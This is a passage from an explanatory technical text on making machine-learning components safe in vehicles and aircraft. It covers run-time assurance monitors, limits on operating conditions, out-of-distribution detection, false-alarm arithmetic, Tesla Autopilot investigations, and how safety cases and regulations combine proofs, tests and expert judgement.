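The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system, with a simple controller in reserve. The simple controller may be slow or clumsy, but engineers can verify that it is safe. A switch monitors the system's state and hands control to the simple controller when a fixed rule applies. Aircraft engineers call this approach run-time assurance.

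The switch to the simple controller has to happen while that controller can still recover the system, even after the worst thing the complex controller might do before the switch takes effect. If the switch happens only once the system is unsafe, the simple controller may be unable to prevent an accident.

Suppose the example car's simple controller does nothing but brake. The car is travelling at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle, the switch takes $\tau$ seconds to act, the network might accelerate at up to $a$ in that time, and the brakes then slow the car at rate $b$. The switch must act when the obstacle is no closer than

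$$d = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

The first two terms are the distance the car covers during the delay, and the last is its braking distance from the higher speed. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second, acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 6 m/s², $d$ is 27 metres. If the switch happened only when the obstacle was 20 metres away, the car could hit it at 33 km/h.

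On a wet road, where the brakes might manage only 4 m/s², $d$ grows to 37 metres. A car that still used the dry-road threshold could hit the obstacle at 32 km/h. The backup's guarantee therefore has its own operating domain, and someone has to establish how slippery the road is before relying on that guarantee.

Switching too early also causes problems. The car would brake for obstacles that the network was about to avoid, and control might flip rapidly between the two controllers, which engineers call chattering. ASTM International, a standards body, has published F3269, a run-time assurance standard for aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the thinking behind the standard's second revision, discuss how to avoid chattering, and recommend reducing functions gradually instead of cutting them off at once. The standard gives only general guidance on where to put the threshold,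 so each designer has to work out a version of $d$ for her own system.

### Monitoring the system's behaviour

The TaxiNet taxiing system was an early test of this design for a learned component. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how engineers at Collins Aerospace surrounded the network with conventional monitors. The network still steers the aircraft, while the monitors estimate its distance from the centreline without using the network.

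The preferred monitor uses GPS velocity to calculate the distance. A second uses ordinary edge detection to find the painted line, and takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate. If both fail, a third updates the last good estimate using the aircraft's measured acceleration. A selector uses whichever monitor currently has the highest confidence.

A contingency manager then compares the aircraft's position, and the point where it would stop, with the limits of the runway. It can order normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops. The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that each is correct. These proofs avoid much of the difficulty of proving things about images because neither component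 processes them.

To test the monitors, the team trained one network only on morning images and had it taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon, then trained another only on afternoon images and had it taxi at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. According to *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), a paper on the same work, current methods could not verify or certify such a network by itself. The demonstrations are good evidence that monitors can compensate for a bad network, but they don't measure how often the monitors would fail.

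This kind of monitor works whatever caused the error. Whether a shadow, a dirty lens or a rounding error pushes the aircraft off the line, GPS detects the drift. But the monitor needs an independent way to check whether the behaviour is safe, and many tasks have none. If the example car fails to see a pedestrian, only another pedestrian detector could catch the error, and that detector would probably be a neural network too. Cofer lists this as a potential problem and asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

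A behaviour monitor can also record a narrow escape as a success. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) gives the example of a car that must keep 2 metres away from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps aside. The car measures a distance of more than 2 metres and registers no problem, but it would have broken the rule if she had stood still. Detecting such cases requires a causal model of what she would otherwise have done, which is much more complicated than a distance check.

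The taxiing aircraft also has a simple fallback, because it can stop. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues point out that a train can usually stop when a component produces no output, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Its backup has to keep it flying, so the backup is harder to keep simple. Ancel et al. (2024) flew small NASA drones with a run-time assurance system that ran independently of the autopilot. The system assessed risk during the flight and could carry out a contingency manoeuvre automatically or through the pilot.

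### Monitoring the written conditions

When there is no independent check of a component's output, a monitor can still check whether the component is operating in the conditions its designers intended. Engineers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, tested such a monitor on a network that is meant to detect people on a landing pad before an air taxi lands. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports twelve flights using a six-rotor drone in place of the taxi and mannequins in place of people.

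The network's ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, inside a virtual fence around part of an airfield. The team based these limits on the available training data and their own judgement. Some flights stayed within the limits, while others were designed to break them, with heights as low as 10 metres or as high as 80, a speed of 15 m/s, or the camera tilted by 45 degrees.

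The drone recorded 6,993 images. The team picked 587 at random and marked the mannequins in them by hand, which gave 684 objects to find.

| Images | Precision: share of detections that were correct | Recall: share of mannequins found |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the ODD only | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Ignoring images from outside the ODD made the network much more reliable, but the size of the improvement depends on the mix of flights. The team planned several flights to leave the ODD, so an operator who rarely left it would gain less. The network also missed 13% of the mannequins inside the ODD, and no attribute monitor can detect or prevent those misses.

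Torens and colleagues note that the drone could hover over the pad for a few seconds and the network can process up to 15 images a second, so the network would have many chances to find a person. But consecutive images look so alike that it could well miss the person in all of them.

The monitors had no control over the aircraft, and the team calculated these figures after the flights. The team also left out the separate monitor hardware that certification would require. The experiment therefore tested whether the limits were useful, but not whether a monitor could abort a landing in time.

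An attribute monitor is only as accurate as its measurements. The drone's GPS gives its height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the software has to subtract the mapped height of the terrain. If the map were wrong by 10 metres, the boundary would be too. Attributes that nobody listed are a bigger problem. On the twelfth flight, the team had stuck three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens, but the drone's height (40 metres), speed (5 m/s) and camera angle (straight down) were all comfortably within their limits.

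### A running estimate instead of a boundary

An attribute monitor normally gives a yes or a no, even when conditions change gradually, as light does at dusk. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose calculating a confidence score that changes with the conditions. Their example is a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians.

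They begin with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace it back through its possible causes to measurable conditions, including fog, sun angle, road surface and speed. These conditions become nodes in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, with a table of conditional probabilities for each node. Other nodes represent how complete the training data are, how well the developers tested the detector, and how uncertain the detector is. The method estimates this uncertainty by running the detector several times with different neurons randomly switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary.

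During a drive, the software enters the current conditions as evidence $e$ and calculates the probability of safe behaviour $q$:

$$P(q \mid e) = \frac{P(q, e)}{P(e)}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the detector works 97% of the time in rain by day and 85% of the time in rain at dusk. If the car measures both rain and dusk, the estimate is 85%. If its light sensor has failed, the calculation uses how often it is dusk when it rains at this hour. If that is 30% of the time, the estimate is $0.7 \times 0.97 + 0.3 \times 0.85$, or about 93%. A yes-or-no monitor would have to treat the conditions as either day or dusk, with no light measurement to decide between them.

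Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a script that changed the weather while the software updated its score. They did not report whether the detector performed worse when the score was lower. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and they may know very little about how a network behaves in fog, so a score of 93% could look far more precise than it is.

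Simulated drives can refine the model, but the results need checking. The pair also used decision trees to learn tighter ODD limits from simulated runs. One learned rule excludes the car above about 44 km/h, while another admits it above about 57 km/h in rain of up to 1.84 cm an hour, with the other conditions unchanged. A car could therefore re-enter the domain by speeding up in heavy rain, which an engineer would not knowingly allow.

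### Monitoring for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can look for unlisted dangers by comparing each input with the training data. The DLR team calculated four numbers for every image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and the share of the image made up of edges. On the flight with tape on the lens, the first three were similar to those from other flights. The edge share was at most 0.01 on that flight and at least 0.1 on the comparison flights, so any threshold between these values would have detected the blur.

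An image can also be unusual only in its combination of values. A very bright image with few edges might be strange even if the training data include plenty of bright images and plenty with few edges. To catch these, Torens and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers for the new image, $\mu$ is the average over the training images, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The monitor rejects the image if $D(x)$ exceeds a cutoff. A lower cutoff rejects more bad images but makes the person detector unavailable more often.

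Four summary numbers can be enough to detect a blurred lens, but not an unfamiliar vehicle in an otherwise ordinary street. To detect the vehicle, developers often measure how far an input is from familiar ones in the network's learned representation, the internal features it uses to distinguish inputs. Dietterich explains that this can fail because training gives a network only the features it needs for its task, and these may not separate new things from familiar ones.

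Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten categories in CIFAR-10 and then tested it on images from the other four. Training had moved each familiar category away from the centre of the network's 384-dimensional feature space. Most of the new images stayed near the centre, but others landed among the familiar ones, where no measure of distance could distinguish them. Dietterich concludes that no method can be guaranteed to detect all novelty.

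Training on far more varied data should help this sort of monitor, because a network that has learned features for almost everything on a street is more likely to have some that distinguish a new kind of vehicle. But the monitor detects unfamiliar images rather than errors. The network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly, or misread one that looks like thousands in its training set.

### What a detector can learn

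Fang and several colleagues showed in 2022 that, in some general settings, no method can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs from familiar examples alone. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) develop the argument in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

Suppose a share $\pi$ of new inputs is unfamiliar. A detector $h$ makes errors on familiar inputs at rate $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ and on unfamiliar ones at rate $R_{\text{out}}(h)$. For detection to be learnable, this must hold for every $\pi$ below 1:

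$$\min_h \big[(1-\pi)R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi R_{\text{out}}(h)\big] = (1-\pi)\min_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi \min_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

A single detector must be able to do as well on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs as the best detector for each.

The condition fails when the two kinds of input overlap. Suppose a monitor rejects any image brighter than some threshold. Familiar images are spread evenly between brightness 0.4 and 0.8, and unfamiliar ones evenly between 0.7 and 1, so no threshold separates them completely. A threshold of 0.8 accepts every familiar image but also a third of the unfamiliar ones. A threshold of 0.7 rejects every unfamiliar image but also a quarter of the familiar ones.

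If fewer than about 43% of new images are unfamiliar, 0.8 gives fewer errors overall, and otherwise 0.7 does. The training images can't show which value will do better, and more of the same kind wouldn't help, because they contain no information about how common or how bright the unfamiliar images will be.

Fang and colleagues add that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. The tape on the drone's lens was an easy case, since the edge scores of blurred and clear images didn't overlap. A developer worried about particular changes, such as fog or a dirty lens, can also collect examples of them, so that she isn't working only from familiar data.

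Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, observe that detectors work reasonably well in practice, and find the earlier theory too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learning, where one number of examples must be enough for every problem in a class, from non-uniform learning, where the number may depend on the problem. Several of the negative results become positive under the second, weaker definition. This is encouraging for research, but less so for a safety engineer, who may not know whether she has enough data for the method to succeed.

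### How many alarms are real

Even an excellent monitor produces mostly false alarms if real exits are rare. Suppose the example car leaves its ODD on one trip in 10,000. Its monitor catches 99% of these exits and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary trips. A million trips would produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips with an exit | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Ordinary trips | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
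| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real. For any classifier that can withhold its answers, Zoppi and colleagues recommend measuring both the share of errors it catches and the share of withheld answers that were wrong. A developer who reported only that the monitor catches 99% of errors would be hiding the 9,999 false alarms.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one ordinary trip in 10,000. This is hard to achieve when a monitor checks every camera image, because a 20-minute trip at ten images a second has 12,000 images. If the monitor wrongly rejected one image in 10,000, with errors independent between images, about 70% of trips would have at least one false alarm.

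Designers can require several consecutive images to look wrong before the monitor raises an alarm, but this uses up time that the backup controller may need. They can also require alarms from two different monitors. If each had the rates in the example and their errors were independent, about half of the joint alarms would be real, and the pair would still catch 98% of exits. But heavy spray might well cause errors in both at once, so the true figures would probably be worse.

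How much 10,000 false alarms matter depends on how the car responds. Passengers may barely notice if it slows down for a few seconds, as the taxiing aircraft does, but if it stops in a live lane each time, the monitor could cause more harm than it prevents. The argument for monitoring is therefore strongest when the backup action is safe and disrupts little.

### When a person has to notice

Many designs hand control to a person when the monitor raises an alarm. In the DLR design, a warning light comes on and a counter shows how many images the monitor has rejected in the last 30 seconds. The pilot can then look at the camera picture and decide whether to abort. This is reasonable for a trained pilot who has time to look, but much less so for someone who has had hundreds of false alarms or has watched a car drive itself without incident for a year.

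Some driver assistance systems leave the driver to decide whether conditions are suitable. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's steering and speed control system, drove into a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had designed Autopilot for roads with controlled entrances and exits, where vehicles don't cross, but the driver could still use it on this highway.

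The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order changes, reported on the crash in 2017. It recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers add safeguards to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five replied, but Tesla gave no formal response for years. During a later investigation, Tesla told the NTSB that such limits did not apply to a level 2 system, because the driver decides where its use is acceptable.

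Tesla's position is consistent with the SAE levels, since at level 2 the driver must supervise the whole time. But it relies on constant supervision, which people are unreliable at. In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, in very similar circumstances, and its driver also died. The type of road is also among the easiest attributes to monitor, because a car can look it up on a map. General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to highways that it had mapped.

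The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can require recalls, opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2021. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add alerts and further checks on drivers, including when they used the steering feature away from controlled-access highways, but it didn't restrict the feature to those highways. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the recall had worked, partly because updated cars were still crashing.

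NHTSA later opened investigations into Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also requires supervision. In October 2025, it began examining reports that cars using the system had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. An investigation opened a year earlier is more relevant to monitoring, because it examines whether the software can detect poor visibility and respond to it. NHTSA opened it after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian.

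## Safety cases, and how formal and informal confidence are combined

Suppose a company asks an aviation authority to let an aircraft taxi itself using a camera and a neural network. The company can submit a proof, records of several thousand test runs and the design of a monitor, but each leaves gaps. Many safety engineers therefore want the company to set out its reasoning as an explicit argument, so that people who disagree can dispute a particular step.

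A safety case is this argument together with its evidence. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note that standards and regulations already require safety cases for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control.

### An argument that people can attack

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, using a standard set of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim goes at the top, next to the context in which it should hold and any assumptions. Smaller claims support it from below, and each branch ends in evidence. A small tree for the taxiing aircraft might look like this, with invented figures:

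The first claim in the safety case is that the aircraft stays on the taxiway when it taxis itself. The claim is limited to the ODD, which covers one airport's dry taxiways in daylight at speeds up to 5 m/s. It rests on the assumption that ground crews keep the taxiways clear.

Claim 2. It stays on the taxiway while it is inside the ODD.
    Claim 2.1. The steering keeps it on the taxiway if every position
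               estimate is within 1 metre of the truth.
      Evidence: a proof from the equations of motion.
    Claim 2.2. Inside the ODD, the network's estimates are that accurate.
      Evidence: errors below 1 metre on 99.8% of 20,000 test images.

  Claim 3. It stops on the taxiway if it leaves the ODD.
    Claim 3.1. The monitors detect every exit within 2 seconds.
      Evidence: 300 test runs with deliberate exits, all detected.
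    Claim 3.2. The brakes then stop it before it reaches the edge.
      Evidence: brake tests on dry and wet taxiways.
```

A critic can find a gap in this argument without knowing much about neural networks. The proof under Claim 2.1 assumes every estimate is within 1 metre, but the error was larger on 40 of the 20,000 test images. So although the proof and the test are both sound, together they don't establish Claim 2. To repair the argument, the company could prove that the steering tolerates three bad estimates in a row, and test how often the network makes four in a row. If different teams wrote the proof and the test report, and nobody drew the tree, the company might never notice the mismatch.

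Claim 3.1 has a similar problem, because 300 detections out of 300 don't show that the monitors detect every exit. If the chance of missing an exit is the same in every run, this result shows with 95% confidence that the monitors miss no more than about 1% of exits like those in the tests.

### The stages of AMLAS

The tree above has one short branch for the network, but a real safety case would need much more detail there. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building this part of the argument. Its worked example is a network that recognises road signs. Such a network might miss a stop sign, or confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one. It might also identify a sign correctly but misplace it, so that a car on a motorway brakes for a sign meant only for vehicles leaving it.

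AMLAS has six stages, and the developer works through them while she builds the network. The figures and some details here are invented.

1. Scoping. The developer starts from a safety requirement for the whole car, such as stopping at every stop sign, and works out how much of it depends on the network. If the car also has a map of stop signs, it depends less on the network.
2. Requirements. She turns the network's share into something she can measure, such as detecting a stop sign from 50 metres away on 99.9% of approaches. She also has to argue that a network that meets this requirement would do its part in keeping the car safe.
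3. Data. She decides what the training, validation and test images must contain, such as every kind of light in the ODD and signs partly hidden by branches.
4. Learning. She trains the network and explains her choices, such as its type and size.
5. Verification. She checks that the network meets its requirements on images that she did not use for training.
6. Deployment. She installs it in the car and checks that the whole system still meets the original requirement, for example when the windscreen in front of the camera is dirty.

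If the network fails at dusk in stage 5, she may have to return to stage 2 to change its requirements and to stage 3 to collect more images. Each stage also has an argument pattern, a ready-made branch of the tree with blanks for the details of her system. Patterns save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing one inappropriately can be dangerous. For example, a pattern written for a camera behind a windscreen might have no blank for mud on a farm robot's exposed lens.

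The second stage is probably the hardest to defend. At 99.9%, a car that passes ten stop signs a day would miss one about every hundred days. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether something else in the car would catch the miss, so the developer can't justify the figure from the network alone. The method is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before release, and the paper explicitly excludes large language models.

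### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, applies the same approach to a whole autonomous vehicle. It requires a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, but it doesn't set a minimum number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. Developers choose their own claims and have to show that these claims cover the relevant hazards. The standard includes long lists of prompts about things they might forget, such as poor maintenance and misuse of the vehicle. Developers can often set a prompt aside if they explain why it doesn't apply. An assessor independent of the development team then checks the case.

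The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during service that can show a claim in the safety case is false. Suppose the sign network's safety case includes the claim that it misses no more than one stop sign in 1,000. The operator can compare the network's detections with a map and count the misses. If the network misses five in 1,000, the claim is probably false, even if nobody has crashed.

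Developers choose their own claims, so two companies could both comply while accepting quite different levels of risk. Someone else still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The UN rules of 2026

For automated driving, vehicle authorities increasingly make that decision. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted international rules that use the safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts with shared technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template, and each country, including the United States and China, decides whether to write it into its own law. According to Inside Global Tech's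 *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts cover systems from level 3 upwards.

Manufacturers need a safety management system, a set of procedures for managing safety from design until the last vehicle leaves service. UN News (2026) reports that this system must be audited, and that simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria. The manufacturer also has to submit a safety case for the authority or its assessor to review. Under the drafts, the manufacturer has to show in it that the driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. After release, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report significant safety events.

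According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft of January 2026 requires manufacturers to describe the ODD, covering geographic limits, road types, road conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, other road users and traffic. These correspond fairly closely to the three branches of ISO 34503. But the draft sets no numerical performance requirements, so a manufacturer has to argue that its evidence is enough for the ODD it has described. Authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

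Officials have also been writing guidance on how to interpret the rules. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) describes a proposal from WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, that a safety case should cover dependencies between the values of ODD attributes as well as between the attributes themselves. A lower speed limit in rain would be an example. Under another proposal in the document, a manufacturer that wants to operate in a new area within its existing ODD might not need to change the ODD, provided it has considered the conditions there. It would have to amend the safety case if traffic laws or driving behaviour in the new area differ from those it has allowed for.

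A fleet's crash rate can change greatly with the mix of conditions even if its ODD stays the same, so what counts as considering the conditions matters a lot.

The rules still have gaps. In a paper of 30 September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and some assessment instructions have no matching requirement. In another paper, the UK raised open questions about what a vehicle should do after it leaves its ODD and reaches a minimal risk condition. The FIA, an international federation of motoring and motorsport clubs, welcomed the rules, but its advocacy director called them the beginning of a framework and cautioned against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

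### When the argument becomes paperwork

The main objection to safety cases is that the company that wants to sell the product usually writes them, and it may do so to justify a decision it has already made.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for the Nimrod a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws that led to the fire. He found that many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent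 adviser, did not stop the project from signing off the safety case.

The Nimrod's long operating record did harm because people took it as a reason not to look closely at the design. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that their authors would look for danger.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticises safety cases more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, so an engineer who has to show that a system is safe will tend to find reasons to think it is. The engineer would probably learn more by trying to show that it is unsafe.

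Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby respond to this problem in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They ask the people writing a safety case to also record the reasons a claim might be false, which they call defeaters. The writers must answer each defeater with argument or evidence, change the claim, or openly accept the remaining doubt and explain why it is tolerable. For Claim 2.2 in the taxiway tree, a reviewer might add the defeater that the company took all 20,000 photographs in the morning. The company could answer with results from afternoon images, and the reviewer could then object that all of those came from cloudy afternoons. The finished case includes both the doubts people raised and the reasons they were satisfied.

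Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to ask how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One way to measure this is to compare how likely the evidence $E$ would be if the claim $C$ were true and if it were false:

$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \lnot C)}$$

Suppose the main worry is that the network fails in the afternoon. A good network has a 95% chance of passing a test that uses only morning images, but a network that fails in the afternoon might have a 90% chance. The ratio of these chances is about 1.06, so someone who was 50% confident that the network was good should be only about 51% confident after it passes. The pass is nearly worthless as evidence, even if the test was carried out correctly. If the test instead includes enough afternoon images that the bad network has only a 5% chance of passing, while the good network still has a 95% chance, the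 ratio is 19 and a pass should raise the same person's confidence from 50% to 95%.

Listing unanswered doubts works well against honest carelessness, because a list is much harder to overlook than a missing paragraph. It works less well against a company that records easy doubts and leaves out awkward ones. The method needs reviewers who want to find problems and have the power to delay the product if they do.

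### Proof, tests and judgement on one claim

A company might support claim 2, that the aircraft stays on the taxiway inside its ODD, with formal or informal evidence: a proof like the one from 2022, test runs, or the judgement of experienced engineers and pilots.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | No image that the generator can produce leads to steering that takes the aircraft off the taxiway | The generator covers the images that matter, and the equations describe the aircraft and its computer closely enough | A real image falls outside the generator's range |
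| Testing | An estimate of how often the real aircraft leaves the taxiway | Conditions in service resemble those in the tests, and the system stays the same | A rare condition is absent from the tests, or the record is too short |
| Expert judgement | A reasoned view of which hazards matter and whether the other evidence addresses them | The experts have relevant experience and are free to object | The experts share a blind spot, or are too confident |

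A false assumption behind a proof is harder to notice than a failed test, in which the aircraft visibly runs off the taxiway. If a real camera records glare that the image generator can't produce, the theorem is still true and the verifier still reports success. An expert who has seen a wet taxiway at sunset might notice that glare is missing from the generated images.

Experts are much better at suggesting hazards than at estimating the probability of rare ones. Weather forecasters learn to judge probabilities well because they find out the next day whether it rained. An engineer who estimates that an aircraft will leave the taxiway once in a million runs may not find out during her career whether she was right.

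An authority also can't avoid expert judgement by asking for more proofs or tests, because someone still has to judge whether the generator is realistic enough and the test runs are varied enough. People who call proof objective and judgement subjective are mostly thinking of the calculation inside the proof and overlooking the judgement needed to choose what to prove.

Proofs can make tests more useful. A proof can identify a condition on the network's estimates that keeps the aircraft safe, as in one of the TaxiNet studies. Testers can then check how often the estimates violate that condition, without waiting for the aircraft to leave the taxiway. A few thousand images could reveal a problem that full taxi runs would show only rarely.

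Evidence of different kinds can still share a weakness. Suppose the company photographed the taxiway only in summer. It trained the generator on those photographs and chose its test images from the same collection, so neither the proof nor the tests cover a low December sun. The experts reviewed a report in which every picture had good light. An authority would be mistaken to count the proof, the tests and the expert review as three independent reasons for confidence.

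### Putting a proof and a failure rate together

In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012), Bev Littlewood and John Rushby offer a way to put the apparent certainty of a proof on the same scale as a failure rate from testing. They call a system perfect if it will never fail in service. A proof gives reasons to believe that a system is perfect, but people can still doubt the proof's assumptions and express that doubt as a probability.

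Suppose the assumptions behind the taxiing proof have a 10% chance of being false. If they are true, the aircraft never leaves the taxiway. If they are false, it leaves the taxiway once in 1,000 runs. The chance that it leaves the taxiway on the next run is then

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

Littlewood and Rushby were mainly interested in systems with two channels, such as a complex controller and a simple backup. Engineers can't usually multiply the failure rates of two channels, because the same situation is often hard for both. But they can multiply the main controller's failure rate by the probability that the backup is imperfect, because whether the backup is perfect doesn't change from one situation to the next. Suppose the main controller fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 10% chance of being imperfect. Even if an imperfect backup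 failed every time the main controller did, the probability of both failing on a given demand would be 1 in 10,000.

This does not assume that the two channels fail independently in each situation, which is an advantage. But the assessor's uncertainty about the two numbers may still be linked. If the same misunderstanding of the ODD affected both channels, the main controller could fail more often than she thinks in the cases where the backup is imperfect.

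The single figure of 1 in 10,000 also leaves out how the failures are distributed. Over a million runs, the taxiing aircraft has a 90% chance of no failures and a 10% chance of about 1,000. An aircraft with the same average rate, but whose failures occurred at random, would almost certainly have about 100. If the taxiing aircraft's proof does rest on a false assumption, the operator should find out fairly soon, because a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs has a 95% chance of appearing within the first 3,000.

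Tests and the proof can therefore strengthen each other. Suppose the aircraft completes 3,000 runs without leaving the taxiway. Without the proof, and with no prior view about the failure rate, the Bayesian formula used for flight software gives a chance of about 1 in 3,000 that the next run will fail. If the proof supports a 90% belief that the aircraft is perfect, the chance is about 1 in 76,000, or about 25 times lower, even assuming the least favourable failure rate if the aircraft isn't perfect.

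The result depends on the assessor's starting figure of 90%. If she had started at 50%, the same calculation would give about 1 in 11,000. Nobody measured the 90%, and an assessor can't examine a thousand similar proofs and count how many rested on a false assumption.

### Doubts about quantified confidence

Other methods calculate confidence in a safety case's top claim from numbers attached to the claims below it. Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They found that supporters usually offered an example with a plausible result and rarely tested a method by experiment or against historical cases. They also constructed cases in which the methods gave implausible results, and concluded that the methods need much more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

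Suppose an assessor is 99% confident in the steering proof (Claim 2.1), 95% confident in both the network's accuracy (2.2) and the brakes (3.2), but only 20% confident that the monitors detect every exit (3.1). Claim 1 depends on all four, so confidence that the whole argument holds can't be above 20%, even though the average is 77%.

A more cautious rule adds up the doubts. If a claim depends on 20 smaller claims, each with a 1% doubt, the chance that all 20 are true is at least 80%, however the errors are related. This rule is mathematically sound but useless for a large safety case. With 500 claims and the same 1% doubt about each, the doubts add up to 500% and the rule guarantees nothing. Regulators do approve systems based on cases that large, so they are evidently not reasoning this way. They may be assuming much smaller doubts than they could defend, or relying on other reasons to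 trust the system.

In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine-Learning*, Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd (2023) begin by looking for sources of doubt in an argument's assertions about its context, evidence and inferences. In the taxiway tree, the context would be at fault if the ODD left out the angle of the sun. The evidence would be at fault if people had mislabelled the aircraft's position in the test images. The inference would be at fault if accurate estimates on separate images did not imply accurate steering over a whole run. More test images would reduce some of the doubt about the evidence, but they would not fix a fault in the context or the inference.

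Burton and Herd conclude that developers of learned components need qualitative arguments as well as quantitative evidence, and should keep refining the case after deployment. This seems right, because numbers are useful when a stated method produces them from data, as with an error rate on a representative test set. An estimate of the chance that somebody forgot a condition is much less reliable, and reporting it beside the error rate can make the two look equally solid. Asking assessors for such estimates still has some value, because they have to defend a stated figure like 90%, whereas "high confidence" can mean almost anything. Littlewood and Rushby's calculation is probably most useful for showing how much a decision depends on the assessor's figure.

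### Joining proofs and tests in one tool

Once people have agreed on the pieces of a safety case, software can combine them correctly. ScenicProver, a tool by Vin and colleagues, does this for an automatic emergency braking system. In their scenario, regulators require a car to keep at least a set distance from the car in front in a stated percentage of cases or more, with a stated confidence. The maker must submit an argument that its car meets this standard.

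The car has three sensors that estimate the distance to the vehicle in front. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if that vehicle is at least a certain width. The laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the air is free of rain, snow and similar particles. The third sensor is a camera with a neural network, and its accuracy is not guaranteed. The software uses the median of the three estimates.

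Each component has a contract, which states what the component guarantees if certain assumptions hold:

- The perception system gives a distance within a stated margin of error.
- The control system brakes fully if that distance is below a danger threshold for the current speed.
- The brakes then reduce the car's speed by a given amount.

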